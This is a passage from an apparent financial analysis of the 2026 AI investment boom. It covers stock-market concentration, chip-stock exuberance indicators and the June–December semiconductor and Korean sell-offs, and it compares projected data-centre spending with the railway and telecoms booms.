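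Carlson (2026), in *It's a Concentrated World*, argues that concentration is what a rising market looks like. He cites research by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan of Morgan Stanley, who found that the S&P 500 earned above-average returns while concentration was rising and below-average returns while it was falling. When the largest companies do well, they lift both the index and their own weight in it, so the pattern is partly arithmetic. Carlson's argument is a good answer to people who sold in 2018 because the market was already concentrated, but it doesn't help predict when concentration will start to fall.

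### Whether AI "drives" the market

In June, Cembalest wrote that the AI trade had "driven" most of the index's returns, profits and capital spending. His calculation shows which companies the growth came from, but not whether AI caused it. If Apple's profits rose because people bought more phones, the calculation would still count them, because Apple is one of the 42 companies. Including such profits makes the figure too high as a measure of AI's effect.

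It may also be too low, because AI spending raises profits at companies outside the basket. Suppose a cloud company buys $6 billion of equipment from other companies in the index, and the equipment cost them $3 billion to make. The suppliers report $3 billion of profit at once. The cloud company spreads its cost over six years, so it deducts only $1 billion in the first year. The index's combined profits rise by $2 billion before any customer has paid for AI. Carson Group's *Is This Like 1929?* describes the same effect across the whole economy, where investment spending raises total profits as long as household saving and government deficits don't change.

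In September Cembalest found some evidence of this. The share of S&P 500 companies expected to increase their earnings normally follows a monthly survey of manufacturers by about six months. Since the AI boom began, the share has been much higher than the survey would predict. He attributed the difference to a "trickle-down effect" from the hyperscalers, whose capex and R&D had risen from $460 billion in 2024 to $870 billion over the latest twelve months.

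The timing fits, but Cembalest had estimated in May that tax cuts and lower tariffs were adding stimulus worth about 2% of GDP in 2026, which would also raise earnings at many companies. A survey of manufacturers may also track an index with many service companies less well than it used to.

More direct evidence comes from the suppliers. Capital Group's *How AI is reshaping U.S. equity markets* notes that industrial, utility and materials companies were among the better performers in early 2026, and that buyers were waiting years for some of the electrical gear data centres need. Cambridge Associates cites Empirical Research Partners' basket of 48 large companies that benefit from AI spending, including metals and capital-equipment companies as well as chip makers. These companies accounted for 42% of the market's return over twelve months, and analysts expected them to account for nearly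 half of its earnings growth in 2026. Some would do well without AI because electricity grids need rebuilding anyway, but a fund that sells Microsoft to buy a transformer maker may still depend on Microsoft's orders.

Bianco's figures seem to point the other way. Over the past year, the six-month correlation between his AI companies and the rest of the index turned slightly negative, so one half tended to rise when the other fell, which makes the index steadier. If the AI half typically swings by 25% a year and the other half by 15%, the whole index swings by about 15% when the two are unrelated and by 19% when their correlation is 0.8. But a negative correlation can simply result from investors moving money from one half to the other. It is little help in predicting what would happen if the orders stopped, because they continued throughout the months Bianco measured.

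### The case that the leaders have earned their weight

The AI companies are large partly because they are very profitable. In the January outlook, Cembalest compared each sector's share price, relative to the book value of its assets, with its return on equity. More profitable sectors had higher valuations, and technology's valuation was roughly in line with its profits. He also calculated that rising valuations accounted for only about 3 percentage points of the index's 18% gain in 2025, and earnings growth for the rest. The 28 direct AI companies owed just 5% of the index's net debt.

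This is a strong reply to the claim that investors have bid up companies with no real profits, but it doesn't show that the price is right. On the inferred figures, the 42 companies made up 53% of the index's value but 34% of its earnings, so investors were paying about 2.2 times as much for each dollar of their profit as for a dollar of profit from the rest of the index. That makes sense only if their profits keep growing faster. At the pace of the past three years, 36% a year for the 42 companies and 6% for the rest, their earnings would catch up with the higher price in about three years. If their growth slowed to 16%, it would take almost nine years.

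The second part of the case is that growth has spread. Cembalest wrote in September that earnings growth was broader than in 2024 and 2025, when AI was the main source. The hyperscalers' shares had also trailed the index during 2026, after returning roughly three times as much as the index between 2022 and 2025. *Top Market Takeaways*, from JPMorgan's retail arm, Chase, is optimistic about the wider range of winners. It calls AI a "broad ecosystem", not a single narrow trade, and cites the rise in memory and other chip companies.

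Cambridge Associates objects that many of the newer winners sell to the same five customers, so the market looks more diversified than it is. This seems right for chip and memory makers. The objection would matter less if companies elsewhere were using AI to raise their profits, since those gains would outlast a cut in data-centre construction, but so far there is little sign of that. TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026) reports that Apollo's Slok found no financial payoff from AI outside the technology sector by October. His finding is compatible with Cembalest's, because a company can profit from selling to data-centre builders without gaining anything from using AI. Growth has broadened, but much of the new growth still seems to depend on data-centre spending.

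### AI in both shares and bonds

Investors traditionally hold bonds to limit their losses when shares fall. On 18 August Gabriela Santos, chief market strategist for the Americas at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, warned on Bloomberg television that AI had made this protection less reliable. Investors who owned both shares and corporate bonds were now exposed to the AI build-out through both, as 金融界 reported. High-grade bond sales had set records for four months in a row.

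Santos was still optimistic about AI, but she argued that spreading money across industries, regions or even asset types no longer guaranteed diversification, as July's fall in chip shares had shown. According to 凤凰网, she saw US Treasuries, gold and core property (established buildings with steady rents) as the only remaining sources of clearly different returns. She also advised investors to study each hyperscaler's bonds separately because the special-purpose vehicles behind some of the debt were becoming more complicated.

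For an ordinary saver, the overlap is still small. A portfolio with 60% in an S&P 500 fund and 40% in high-grade corporate bonds has about 29% of its money in AI companies' shares and only 2% in the six hyperscalers' bonds. If AI shares fell by 20%, the portfolio would lose almost 6%. If the hyperscalers' bonds fell by 8%, as SpaceX's longest bond did last summer, it would lose less than 0.2%. Bonds from other AI borrowers could add to the loss, but most of it would still come from the shares.

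The overlap is larger for pension funds and insurers that also own private loans to data centres, infrastructure funds or shares in AI labs. They may hold AI investments in five or six asset categories without adding them up. In *AI-conscious asset allocation*, Cembalest, Gross and colleagues advise such investors to estimate the AI risk within each type of asset and then across the whole portfolio.

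They also suggest spreading AI's returns and risks across the full range of assets, which fits awkwardly with Santos's warning. An investor who swaps some Nvidia shares for a loan to a data centre will probably lose less in a slump, but both investments would suffer, while a Treasury bond probably would not. Their other main recommendation is to choose AI investments actively instead of buying the index. That may be good advice, but J.P. Morgan Asset Management generally earns higher fees on actively managed funds than on index funds.

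## Signs of exuberance in chip and AI hardware stocks

Chip shares led the American market up in the first half of 2026. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX), which tracks 30 large chip companies, more than doubled from 7,083 at the end of 2025 to a record close of 14,635 on 22 June. Cembalest's June paper came out the next day. Besides the dotcom-era price patterns, its page of charts on investor behaviour showed several other measures rising sharply.

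| Indicator | What it measures | Reading | Comparison with 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price against 200-day average | How far the SOX is above its own recent average | Roughly 70–80% on 22 June (inferred) | Over 100% in March 2000 (inferred) |
| Hedge-fund exposure | Share of funds' net holdings in chip and hardware shares | Rising sharply in May | None: chart starts around 2016 |
| Korean margin loans | Money borrowed to buy Korean shares | Rising sharply in early June | None: chart starts in 2010 |
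| Option premiums | Money paid each day for options on chip shares | Rising sharply in May | None: chart starts in 2020 |
| Leveraged chip funds | Shares the funds must trade when the market moves by 1% | Five times the early 2024 level in May | None: chart starts in 2024 |

Only the price chart goes back to the dotcom boom. The other four cover the past two to sixteen years, so they show only that investors were taking unusual risks by recent standards, a weaker claim than the one in the headlines.

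### Prices far above their recent average

A 200-day moving average is the mean of the last 200 closing prices. If a share rises steadily by 2% a month, it will be about 10% above this average, because the average reflects the price of four or five months earlier. The SOX's closing prices suggest that it was 70% to 80% above its average on 22 June 2026. The same calculation gives a gap of more than 100% at the peak in March 2000, so the June 2026 gap was extreme but smaller than the dotcom record.

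A wide gap is a warning because many holders have large recent gains that they can lock in by selling, while recent buyers have none to absorb a fall. But the measure doesn't account for earnings, so it gives the same reading whether a company's shares have doubled because its profits doubled or for no good reason.

### Hedge funds and Korean investors

A hedge fund's net exposure is its bets on rising prices minus its bets on falling ones. When many funds have a large net exposure to the same shares, a fall in price can make them all sell at once, especially if they have borrowed. Some of the increase in exposure before June came from rising share prices. A fund with 10% of its money in chip shares has 18% in them after they double, even if it buys no more. The danger is the same whether exposure grew through price rises or purchases, because it depends on how much the funds might have to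 sell.

In July, Situational Awareness, a fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet margin calls (lenders' demands for more collateral), 金融界 reported. The fund had previously invested in the memory maker Sandisk, whose shares rose 858% in the first half of the year, then lost almost half their value in July.

Korean margin loans carry a similar risk for individuals. Suppose an investor puts in 10 million won, borrows another 10 million and buys 20 million won of shares. A broker that requires the shares to be worth at least 140% of the loan will sell them once they fall 30%, to 14 million won. The investor has 4 million won left after repaying the loan, and the sale pushes prices down for everyone else.

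Cembalest charted these loans in won, without adjusting for the size of the market. When share prices double, investors can borrow twice as much against the same shares, so part of the rise in margin debt came from higher share prices. A ratio of debt to market value would have better shown whether investors were taking more risk.

### Options

A call option gives its buyer, for a fee called the premium, the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Calls let people make large bets with little money, so Cembalest treated heavy call trading by small investors as a sign of exuberance. He also noted that put options, which pay out when prices fall, had become cheap relative to calls, so investors were evidently not paying much for protection.

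Options can also make share prices more volatile. A dealer who has sold calls on a million shares might hold 500,000 shares as a hedge. If the price rises, the calls become more likely to pay out, so the dealer buys perhaps another 200,000 shares. If the price drops back, the dealer sells them again. This trading amplifies price moves in both directions, but only if dealers have sold more options than they have bought. Total premiums don't show whether they have. Premiums also rise with share prices and volatility, even when the number of contracts stays the same.

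### Why leveraged funds sell when prices fall

A leveraged exchange-traded fund promises a multiple of an index's daily return, usually two or three times. To keep that promise it has to adjust its holdings near the end of every trading day. Take a fund with $10 billion of assets and twice the index's exposure, on a day when the index falls by 5%:

| | Before the fall | After the fall | After rebalancing |
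|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's assets | $10bn | $9bn | $9bn |
| Exposure to chip shares | $20bn | $19bn | $18bn |
| Exposure divided by assets | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

If an index falls 5%, a fund with $10 billion of assets and twice the index's exposure loses $1 billion. Its exposure falls from $20 billion to $19 billion, but it now needs only $18 billion, so it must sell $1 billion of shares. After a 5% rise, it would have to buy $1 billion. In general, the amount it trades equals its assets multiplied by the index's move and by L × (L – 1), where L is the multiple. For a fund of the same size with a multiple of three, L × (L – 1) is 6 instead of 2, so the same 5% fall would force it to sell $3 billion.

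Funds that bet against chip shares push prices in the same direction as bullish ones. For a fund that promises the opposite of the index's return, L is –1 and L × (L – 1) is 2, so the fund also has to sell when prices fall. Growth in bearish funds therefore doesn't offset the effect of bullish ones.

New investment can offset this selling. If people put $500 million into the first fund after the fall, its assets return to $9.5 billion and it needs $19 billion of exposure, which it already has. Buyers who see each fall as a bargain can therefore keep leveraged funds from selling, and the funds sell most when those buyers stop buying.

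It is uncertain how much trading by leveraged chip funds moved prices in 2026. On 5 June US-traded chip shares fell by about 10% and lost $1.3 trillion, which implies that they had been worth about $12.6 trillion. If, for illustration, the funds held $50 billion at an average multiple of 2.5, they would have had to sell $19 billion that day, or about 0.15% of the value of the shares. The funds can't have started the fall, but they probably deepened it, because that is still a lot to sell within a short period when other investors are nervous.

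### The June sell-offs

The SOX fell 10.3% on 5 June, its worst day since March 2020, according to Reuters' *Chip slump erases $1.3tr in stock value* (2026). The selloff began with Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips and had just reported results below investors' high expectations. A strong American jobs report had also revived fears of higher interest rates. Marvell, another chip designer, lost 17% and Nvidia about 6%, according to Pakistan Today's *Chip rout wipes $1.3tn off US semiconductor stocks* (2026). The SOX was still up 73% for the year.

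South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, which depends heavily on the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, fell 8.3% on 8 June. Investors were worried about interest rates and the end of the boom in chip profits, according to Jun (2026), in *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle*.

Both markets then recovered completely. By 22 June the SOX had risen 19% from its level on 5 June and set a record high, and the KOSPI had gained 22% in two weeks. An investor who sold on the evening of the 5 June crash, believing the boom was over, would have missed these gains.

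On 23 June the KOSPI fell 9.99%. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks drop nearly 10 pct on big tech sell-offs* (2026) attributes the drop to concerns about the cost of AI infrastructure, SpaceX's plan to sell bonds and a fall in technology shares in New York. Jun (2026), in *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%*, attributes it to investors taking profits after a long rise. Both articles report that foreign investors sold off chip shares, which Korean individuals bought.

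### July and after

The KOSPI regained almost 9% over the next two days, then fell 5.8% on 26 June (Jun, 2026, *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips*). It fell much further in July.

| Date | KOSPI close | Change on the day | Change since 22 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 9,115 | | |
| 23 June | 8,204 | –10.0% | –10% |
| 26 June | 8,411 | –5.8% | –8% |
| 13 July | 6,807 | –9.0% | –25% |
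| 28 July | 6,024 | –10.8% | –34% |

SK hynix shares fell 15% on 13 July, despite having just made a successful debut in New York (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off*). By 28 July the KOSPI had fallen more than 30% from its peak, enough to wipe out the borrower in the example above if that person had bought at the peak. Cembalest wrote in September that investors in Asia had been unwinding borrowed positions as prices fell, as his June chart of margin loans would suggest.

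The SOX, a US index of semiconductor stocks, lost 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008. It moved at least 2% within the day on all 22 trading days, and its companies lost $2.2 trillion in market value, according to 金融界's *7月美股半导体股票承受着“危机级别”波动* (2026). Its 60-day annualized volatility reached about 66%, equivalent to typical daily moves of around 4%, compared with a peak of about 75% in the 2008 financial crisis.

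Borrowing explains the speed of the falls better than their cause. Investors had begun to doubt that technology companies could keep raising their capital spending, and cheaper open AI models suggested that customers might need fewer chips. Lee (2026), in *'Black Tuesday'*, links the crash of 28 July partly to competition from ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese maker of memory chips. The five indicators measured how badly investors would be hurt if something went wrong, but could not have predicted any of these developments.

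Chip shares recovered in August and September, then fell again:

| Date | SOX close | Against the 22 June record |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | about 11,270 | –23% |
| 6 October | 13,218 | –10% |
| 16 October | 11,137 | –24% |
| 30 November | 9,439 | –36% |
| 4 December | 9,362 | –36% |

The SOX fell for eight straight trading days in October, losing 15.7%, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). Over roughly the same period, from 6 to 19 October, the S&P 500 fell only 1.6%. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, calculates that the SOX lost 15% in October and 12% in November, its first consecutive monthly falls of more than 10% since 2008. Nvidia dropped 25% in November, its worst month since April 2022, but Broadcom lost less than 1%. By then, investors were distinguishing between chip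 companies more than they had in July, when every company in the index fell.

The SOX fell 6.4% on 4 December (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). It was still 32% higher than at the start of the year but below its 23 April level, so it had lost everything it gained in the last two months of the rally.

### Whether Cembalest called it

In his September review, Cembalest counted the bursting of "the Korea/semiconductor/memory stock bubble" among the things he got right. He wrote that Korean and chip shares began to fall almost immediately after the June paper, which he dated 23 June.

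The paper's timing was remarkable for American chip shares, since the SOX had set its record the day before. It was less impressive for Korean shares, whose 10% fall had almost certainly happened before anyone read the paper, because the Seoul market closed on 23 June at 2:30 a.m. New York time. A reader who sold Korean shares at that day's closing price would still have avoided a further 27% loss by 28 July.

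The near-perfect timing was partly luck. Cembalest's chart of chip prices ran to 15 June, his margin-loan figures to 5 June and his hedge-fund figures to May. If he had published the same charts two weeks earlier, chip shares would then have risen by nearly a fifth before falling.

The June call also sounded firmer in the September review, which added the phrase "look out below." In June, Cembalest presented the charts as examples of investor exuberance, without forecasting when prices would fall or by how much. Exuberance can last for years, so such a warning would have been hard to prove wrong.

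How good the warning looks also depends on the date. In early October the SOX was within 10% of its record, and the warning looked like an accurate prediction of a brief correction. By December the index was well below its July low, and the warning looked much better. Cembalest's list of misses includes the "outsized gains" in Korea, Taiwan and Japan over the preceding year. An investor who stayed out of Korea missed those gains but also avoided the crash.

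### How often such warnings are wrong

The price chart has too few cases to estimate how often a gap this large between the SOX and its average is a false alarm. The chart begins in 1995, and the gap had reached its June level in only one earlier boom, which ended in a crash.

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You looked for American industries whose shares had at least doubled within two years and had also beaten the market by a wide margin. They found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. On this evidence, a very sharp rise makes a crash much more likely than usual, but a crash follows only about half the time.

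An investor who sold after every one of these sharp rises would have avoided the crashes but given up the gains in industries that didn't crash. The economists found that returns after the rises were not unusually low on average, so those gains must have been large. For example, if half the industries lose 40% and the average return is a gain of 15%, the other half must gain 70%.

Crashes were more likely when prices had also become more volatile and when companies were issuing a lot of new shares. Both were true in June 2026. Reuters noted that SpaceX was about to go public at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, and SK hynix listed in New York a few weeks later. This pattern supports Cembalest's method of looking at several indicators together, but rising chip prices push up all five of his indicators, so they are less independent than they look.

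The SOX meets the study's test for a sharp rise. By early December, less than six months into the two-year period, it was 36% below its record and had nearly met the test for a crash.

A correct warning can come too early to be useful. In a December 1996 speech, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked how investors could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. The S&P 500 doubled before it peaked in March 2000. At the bottom of the crash in October 2002, it was still slightly higher than on the day of his speech.

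### Chip valuations and the dotcom boom

Cembalest also lists as "flashing red" the share of the market made up of companies with high price-to-sales ratios. This ratio was a useful warning in 2000, when many internet companies had no profits to measure. It is harder to interpret for chip companies in 2026. A company valued at ten times its sales is valued at 20 times its earnings if its profit margin is 50%, but 200 times if its margin is 5%.

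Technology companies were very profitable in 2026. In the same paper, Cembalest put the American technology sector's return on equity at 32.6%, the highest of the seven major sectors he compared. At the end of 2025, the price-to-earnings ratio of the AI companies was about 2.2 times that of companies outside the AI basket. If the other companies traded at 20 times earnings, the AI companies traded at 44 times. That is expensive, but Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment, traded at more than 100 times earnings at its peak in 2000.

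Price-to-earnings ratios can be misleading for chip makers, whose profits rise and fall with shortages. A memory company that earns $10 a share in a boom looks cheap at $100, or ten times earnings. If the shortage ends and its earnings drop to $4, the same price is 25 times earnings. Memory makers can look cheapest just before their profits fall, so their shares may be overpriced even when the ratio is low.

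### Inflated forecasts as the warning sign

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, thinks the forecasts behind share prices can be a clearer sign of a bubble than the prices themselves. He made the argument on his blog on 3 June, the day the SOX set its record before the first sell-off. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999'*, Lamont calculated that since 1985 analysts had on average predicted earnings growth of about 13% a year for S&P 500 companies, while actual growth was closer to 7%.

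At 13% a year, $100 of earnings grows to $184 in five years. At 7% it grows to only $140, which is 24% less than investors expected. If they still pay the same multiple of earnings, the share price will also be 24% lower than they expected. They may well pay a lower multiple after such a disappointment, which would make the shortfall larger.

Lamont drew on research by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer, who found that investors who see strong profits expect them to continue. On this view, good results can make a bubble worse. This challenges the defense of chip shares based on earnings, because a share can look reasonably priced against next year's expected profit and still be overpriced if the forecast is too high.

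The 6-point gap between forecasts and results can't by itself identify a bubble. Analysts are too optimistic most of the time, and the gap is an average over four decades in which American shares rose enormously. The warning sign is forecasts that rise unusually fast. By September, revisions to S&P 500 earnings estimates for 2026 were near the top of their historical range, according to Cembalest.

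Those revisions can support either side. Analysts were raising their estimates partly because companies had earned more than expected, so the earlier forecasts for 2026 had been too low. But Lamont's argument is about growth over the next five years, which the 2026 results can't settle, and he warned about just this kind of surge in optimism after good results.

Investors who trusted earnings had a mixed record. After the crash of 5 June, Ohsung Kwon, chief equity strategist at Wells Fargo, called chip shares "way overbought" but did not think their bull market was over. It lasted about two more weeks, and by 4 December the SOX was 24% lower than when he spoke. At the end of July, Charles Lemonides of the investment firm Valueworks expected a strong rebound but doubted that chip shares would lead the next stage of the bull market. His forecast held up better, as the SOX rose 17% by 6 October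 and then fell to new lows.

Chip shares fell even though hyperscaler spending, cloud revenue and JPMorgan's long-term spending forecast kept rising. Broadcom had beaten analysts' earnings estimates in eight consecutive quarters, but its shares dropped 13% after its latest report. This fits Lamont's view that investors had come to expect more than even very good companies could deliver, but it also fits the simpler explanation that higher interest rates had made investors unwilling to pay as much for the same profits.

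Ehsan relays an early December *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's internal target. This is more direct evidence on the forecasts, because chip makers' expected sales depend partly on OpenAI's commitments to buy computing, which it can't cover at that level of revenue. Flat revenue at one company doesn't prove that forecasts for the whole industry are too high.

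## What a slowdown in spending would do

Chip shares had lost more than a third of their value by December 2026, while spending on data centres was still rising. In late November, JPMorgan's credit strategists Hamid and Rosenbaum expected spending to reach $1.4 trillion in 2027 and quarterly growth to slow sharply by early 2028 and perhaps stop, 东方财富网 reports.

If spending held steady at $1.4 trillion a year, companies would still add about 30 gigawatts of data centres annually, and the world's computing power would keep growing. Investors could nevertheless lose money. Chip makers' sales depend on what customers buy that year, so they would stop growing as soon as spending levelled off, while the builders would still owe debt from several years of purchases.

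### When spending might peak

Other forecasters also expected a slowdown around 2028. Morgan Stanley thought growth in cloud companies' capital spending would drop to 12% that year. Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at the consultancy Capital Economics, expected AI investment to fall by about 10%.

JPMorgan's asset managers were more cautious than its credit strategists. According to Institutional Investor's *Investors Need to Go Beyond Traditional Diversification Rules*, yearly spending in their main scenario peaks at around $1.2 trillion before the end of the decade. In a more optimistic scenario, with "sustained demand", it peaks at about $1.4 trillion and then stays at $1 trillion for many years.

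| Forecaster | What it measures | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan credit strategists | AI capex | Close to flat from early 2028 |
| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies' capex | Grows 12% in 2028 |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | Falls about 10% in 2028 |
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management, main scenario | AI capex | Peaks near $1.2tn before 2030 |
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management, sustained demand | AI capex | Peaks near $1.4tn, then $1tn a year |

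Even the hopeful scenario includes a fall of almost 30% from the peak. In Chief Investment Officer's *Steering a Course Through the AI Capital Investment Boom*, Jared Gross, the asset manager's head of institutional portfolio strategy, expected about $5 trillion of investment over the next five years. The credit strategists' latest total is $7 trillion. The two teams may be counting different things, but Gross's figure averages about $1 trillion a year, which would allow only a short peak above that level.

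Bond sales may give some warning of a slowdown, because builders raise money well before they spend it. JPMorgan expected much of the borrowing in 2027 to pay for construction in 2028. The strategists also expected that companies would at times forecast no increase in capex for the coming quarter, and they found the effect on investors' mood hard to predict, according to 中财网. Some Asian companies were already hesitating in November. Alibaba had indicated that it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres, and Tencent was considering how efficiently it would use its AI spending in 2028, 东方财富网 reports.

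### From flat orders to falling share prices

Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 chips and its customers' demand grows by 40% in a year, so it buys 40,000 more. If demand grows by 20% the following year, it needs only another 28,000. Its orders fall by 30%, even though customers are using more computing. Demand would have to grow by about 29% in that second year to keep orders level.

Cisco went through something similar when the dotcom boom ended. In early 2001 its quarterly sales fell 30%, from $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion, although internet traffic was still growing fast.

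A supplier's shares can fall sharply even if its sales don't drop, because investors pay more for profits they expect to grow. The table shows a chip maker before a slowdown, after its sales stop growing, and after they fall by a fifth. The figures are illustrative and ignore tax.

| | Before | Sales flat | Sales down 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100bn | $100bn | $80bn |
| Production costs | $30bn | $30bn | $24bn |
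| Research and other fixed costs | $15bn | $15bn | $15bn |
| Profit | $55bn | $55bn | $41bn |
| Price as a multiple of profit | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Market value | $1,650bn | $1,100bn | $820bn |
| Change in value | | –33% | –50% |

Shareholders would lose a third of their money just because investors stopped paying for growth. By December the SOX had already fallen by about that much, so its price may have reflected some of the slowdown that JPMorgan forecast for 2028.

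Unlike sellers of rails and fibre, chip makers have some protection from a slowdown, because customers need to replace chips within a few years. But the replacement orders would come late. In 2028, a company that keeps its chips for six years would be replacing those it bought in 2022, before the boom. The $340 billion of AI chips that Hamid expected companies to buy in 2026 would need replacing in 2032, or in 2030 if they last only four years. Even then, replacements would bring in less than half of the $800 billion a year that he expected chip spending to reach by 2030.

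A cut in spending would probably reach chip makers first, because their customers can still cancel some orders before delivery. Other suppliers have longer order books. For example, every major maker of gas turbines has sold out its production through 2030, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence*.

A slowdown would also affect the stock market as a whole. In September Cembalest called S&P 500 earnings growth "highly contingent" on continued spending by the hyperscalers. Even flat spending can help earnings at first and hurt them later because of how accountants treat it. The cloud company in the earlier example buys $6 billion of equipment and deducts the cost over six years, while its suppliers report $3 billion of profit at once. If it makes the same purchase every year, its deductions rise by $1 billion a year until they reach $6 billion.

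| Year of steady buying | Suppliers' profit | Cloud company's deduction | Combined effect on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3bn | $1bn | +$2bn |
| 2 | $3bn | $2bn | +$1bn |
| 3 | $3bn | $3bn | None |
| 4 | $3bn | $4bn | –$1bn |
| 6 | $3bn | $6bn | –$3bn |

These figures exclude what customers pay for the computing. While spending grows quickly, the index's profits rise even if customers pay little for AI. Within a few years of spending levelling off, customers' payments have to cover the deductions.

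### Railways, fibre and data centres

JPMorgan's asset managers studied five earlier investment booms, including railways, oil and gas, and the American highway system, for their September report on asset allocation. Cembalest and colleagues found that some early leaders ran into trouble in nearly every case. Some industries then went through years of competition and bankruptcies, while others quickly came under the control of one company.

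The American railways are a classic case of building ahead of demand. Jay Cooke's bank had sold bonds for the Northern Pacific, a line that could earn little until more people settled along its route. When investors stopped buying the bonds, the bank lent the railway its own money, and the bank failed in September 1873. More than a hundred railways went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, according to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026).

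In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. PIMCO points out that internet traffic grew much more slowly than they had assumed. Equipment makers made the overbuilding worse by lending to their own customers. Lucent, one of the largest, had promised about $8 billion of such financing by 2000. When the customers failed, the equipment makers lost future sales and the money they were owed for past ones. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom six months later.

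| | American railways, to 1873 | Telecoms, to 2001 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main borrowers | Railway companies, many of them new | Old telephone companies and new rivals | Hyperscalers, developers and smaller cloud firms |
| Cash from the business | Little until a line opened | Less than the companies were spending | About equal to capex at the hyperscalers, little at many newer firms |
| Life of the assets | Decades | About 25 years for fibre | Four to six years for chips, decades for buildings |
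| Use of the assets | Many lines ran ahead of traffic | About 7% of fibre in use in 2002 | Tenants had leased over 80% of capacity under construction |

The hyperscalers are much stronger borrowers than the railways or most telecoms companies were. Counting more of their obligations than usual, J.P. Morgan Asset Management puts their net debt at 1.3 times EBITDA, compared with 2.7 times for the typical investment-grade company.

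The hyperscalers' cash-flow advantage over the telecoms companies has nearly gone. Capex took up roughly 60% of the five companies' operating cash flow in 2025 and was on course to take essentially all of it in 2026. In May PIMCO found that the hyperscalers were spending a smaller share of their cash flow than the telecoms companies had during their boom. At the time, analysts expected capex of nearly $690 billion in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027. Both forecasts have since risen by at least 15%, so the gap must be narrower than PIMCO calculated.

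In a study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, William Gildea found about 200 booms that required physical construction. Three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak (Warren and Gildea, 2026, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*). A 58% fall from its June record would take the SOX to about 6,150, roughly a third below its level on 4 December.

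The three-in-four figure may be too high, because people tend to remember a period of heavy investment as a boom if it ended badly. Greenwood, Shleifer and You, who chose their cases by price rises alone, found that about half ended in a crash. Both results suggest that such booms commonly end in a bust, but neither indicates when a bust might come.

### How full the data centres are

JPMorgan's asset managers often argue that AI is different from the dotcom boom, after which only 7% of fibre was in use. By contrast, tenants have leased most of the data centres now under construction, and only 1.4% of space in the main American markets is vacant. About 80% of existing capacity is in use, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Does circularity in AI deals warn of a bubble*.

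The contrast is smaller than it looks, because digging the trench is the main expense in laying fibre and telecoms companies added many spare strands at little extra cost. Leaving 93% of the strands dark therefore wasted less than 93% of the money. An idle data centre full of chips would waste far more money per unit of unused capacity.

A lease also shows only that a tenant has promised to pay. The tenants are mostly hyperscalers and other cloud companies, which have to find customers of their own. During the telecoms boom, companies such as Global Crossing and Qwest sold each other network capacity, which made demand look stronger than it was.

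Revenue from customers is a better test. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. It would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of those that companies have committed to open in the next two years.

Those two estimates imply that yearly costs will almost quadruple in two years. If yearly costs are 100 today, revenue is 143, and two years of 64% annual growth would raise it to about 385. The table shows how much of the costs in two years other growth rates would cover.

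| Yearly revenue growth for two years | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 40% | 73% |
| 56% | 90% |
| 64% | 100% |

The three largest cloud businesses together grew by 56% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the required growth is fast but possible. If growth were 40%, the rate Amazon's chief executive expects for AWS, revenue would fall more than a quarter short of the cost. Companies could reduce the shortfall by cancelling chip orders and leaving some buildings unfinished, but this would hurt their suppliers.

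Falling share prices would also make it harder for the AI labs to raise money. If a lab then cut its orders, cloud companies would have spare capacity just as they finished building more.

### Chips that age while they wait

Railway track and fibre could sit idle for years and still be useful when traffic arrived. The Northern Pacific completed its line to the Pacific coast in 1883, ten years after its banker failed. Internet companies later used fibre that had sat idle after 2001, although most of the original investors had lost their money by then.

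Suppose a gigawatt of data centres, at Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion, stood empty for four years. Computing equipment with a six-year life would lose two thirds of its $28 billion value, or almost $19 billion. The building and power infrastructure, which might last 30 years, would lose less than $2 billion. In total, the owner would lose half the investment. A fibre cable with a 25-year life would lose 16% of its value over the same period.

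The owner can avoid most of this by waiting for customers before installing chips. A building with a power connection would keep much of its value. PIMCO notes that computing capacity, unlike a railway, can serve distant customers.

Chips' short lives also shorten a glut. If companies stop buying, much of the surplus wears out or becomes obsolete within about five years, whereas surplus railways can compete for the same traffic for decades. This helps owners who survive the slump, but a lender whose loan falls due during it can't wait for the surplus to clear.

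### What happens to the lenders

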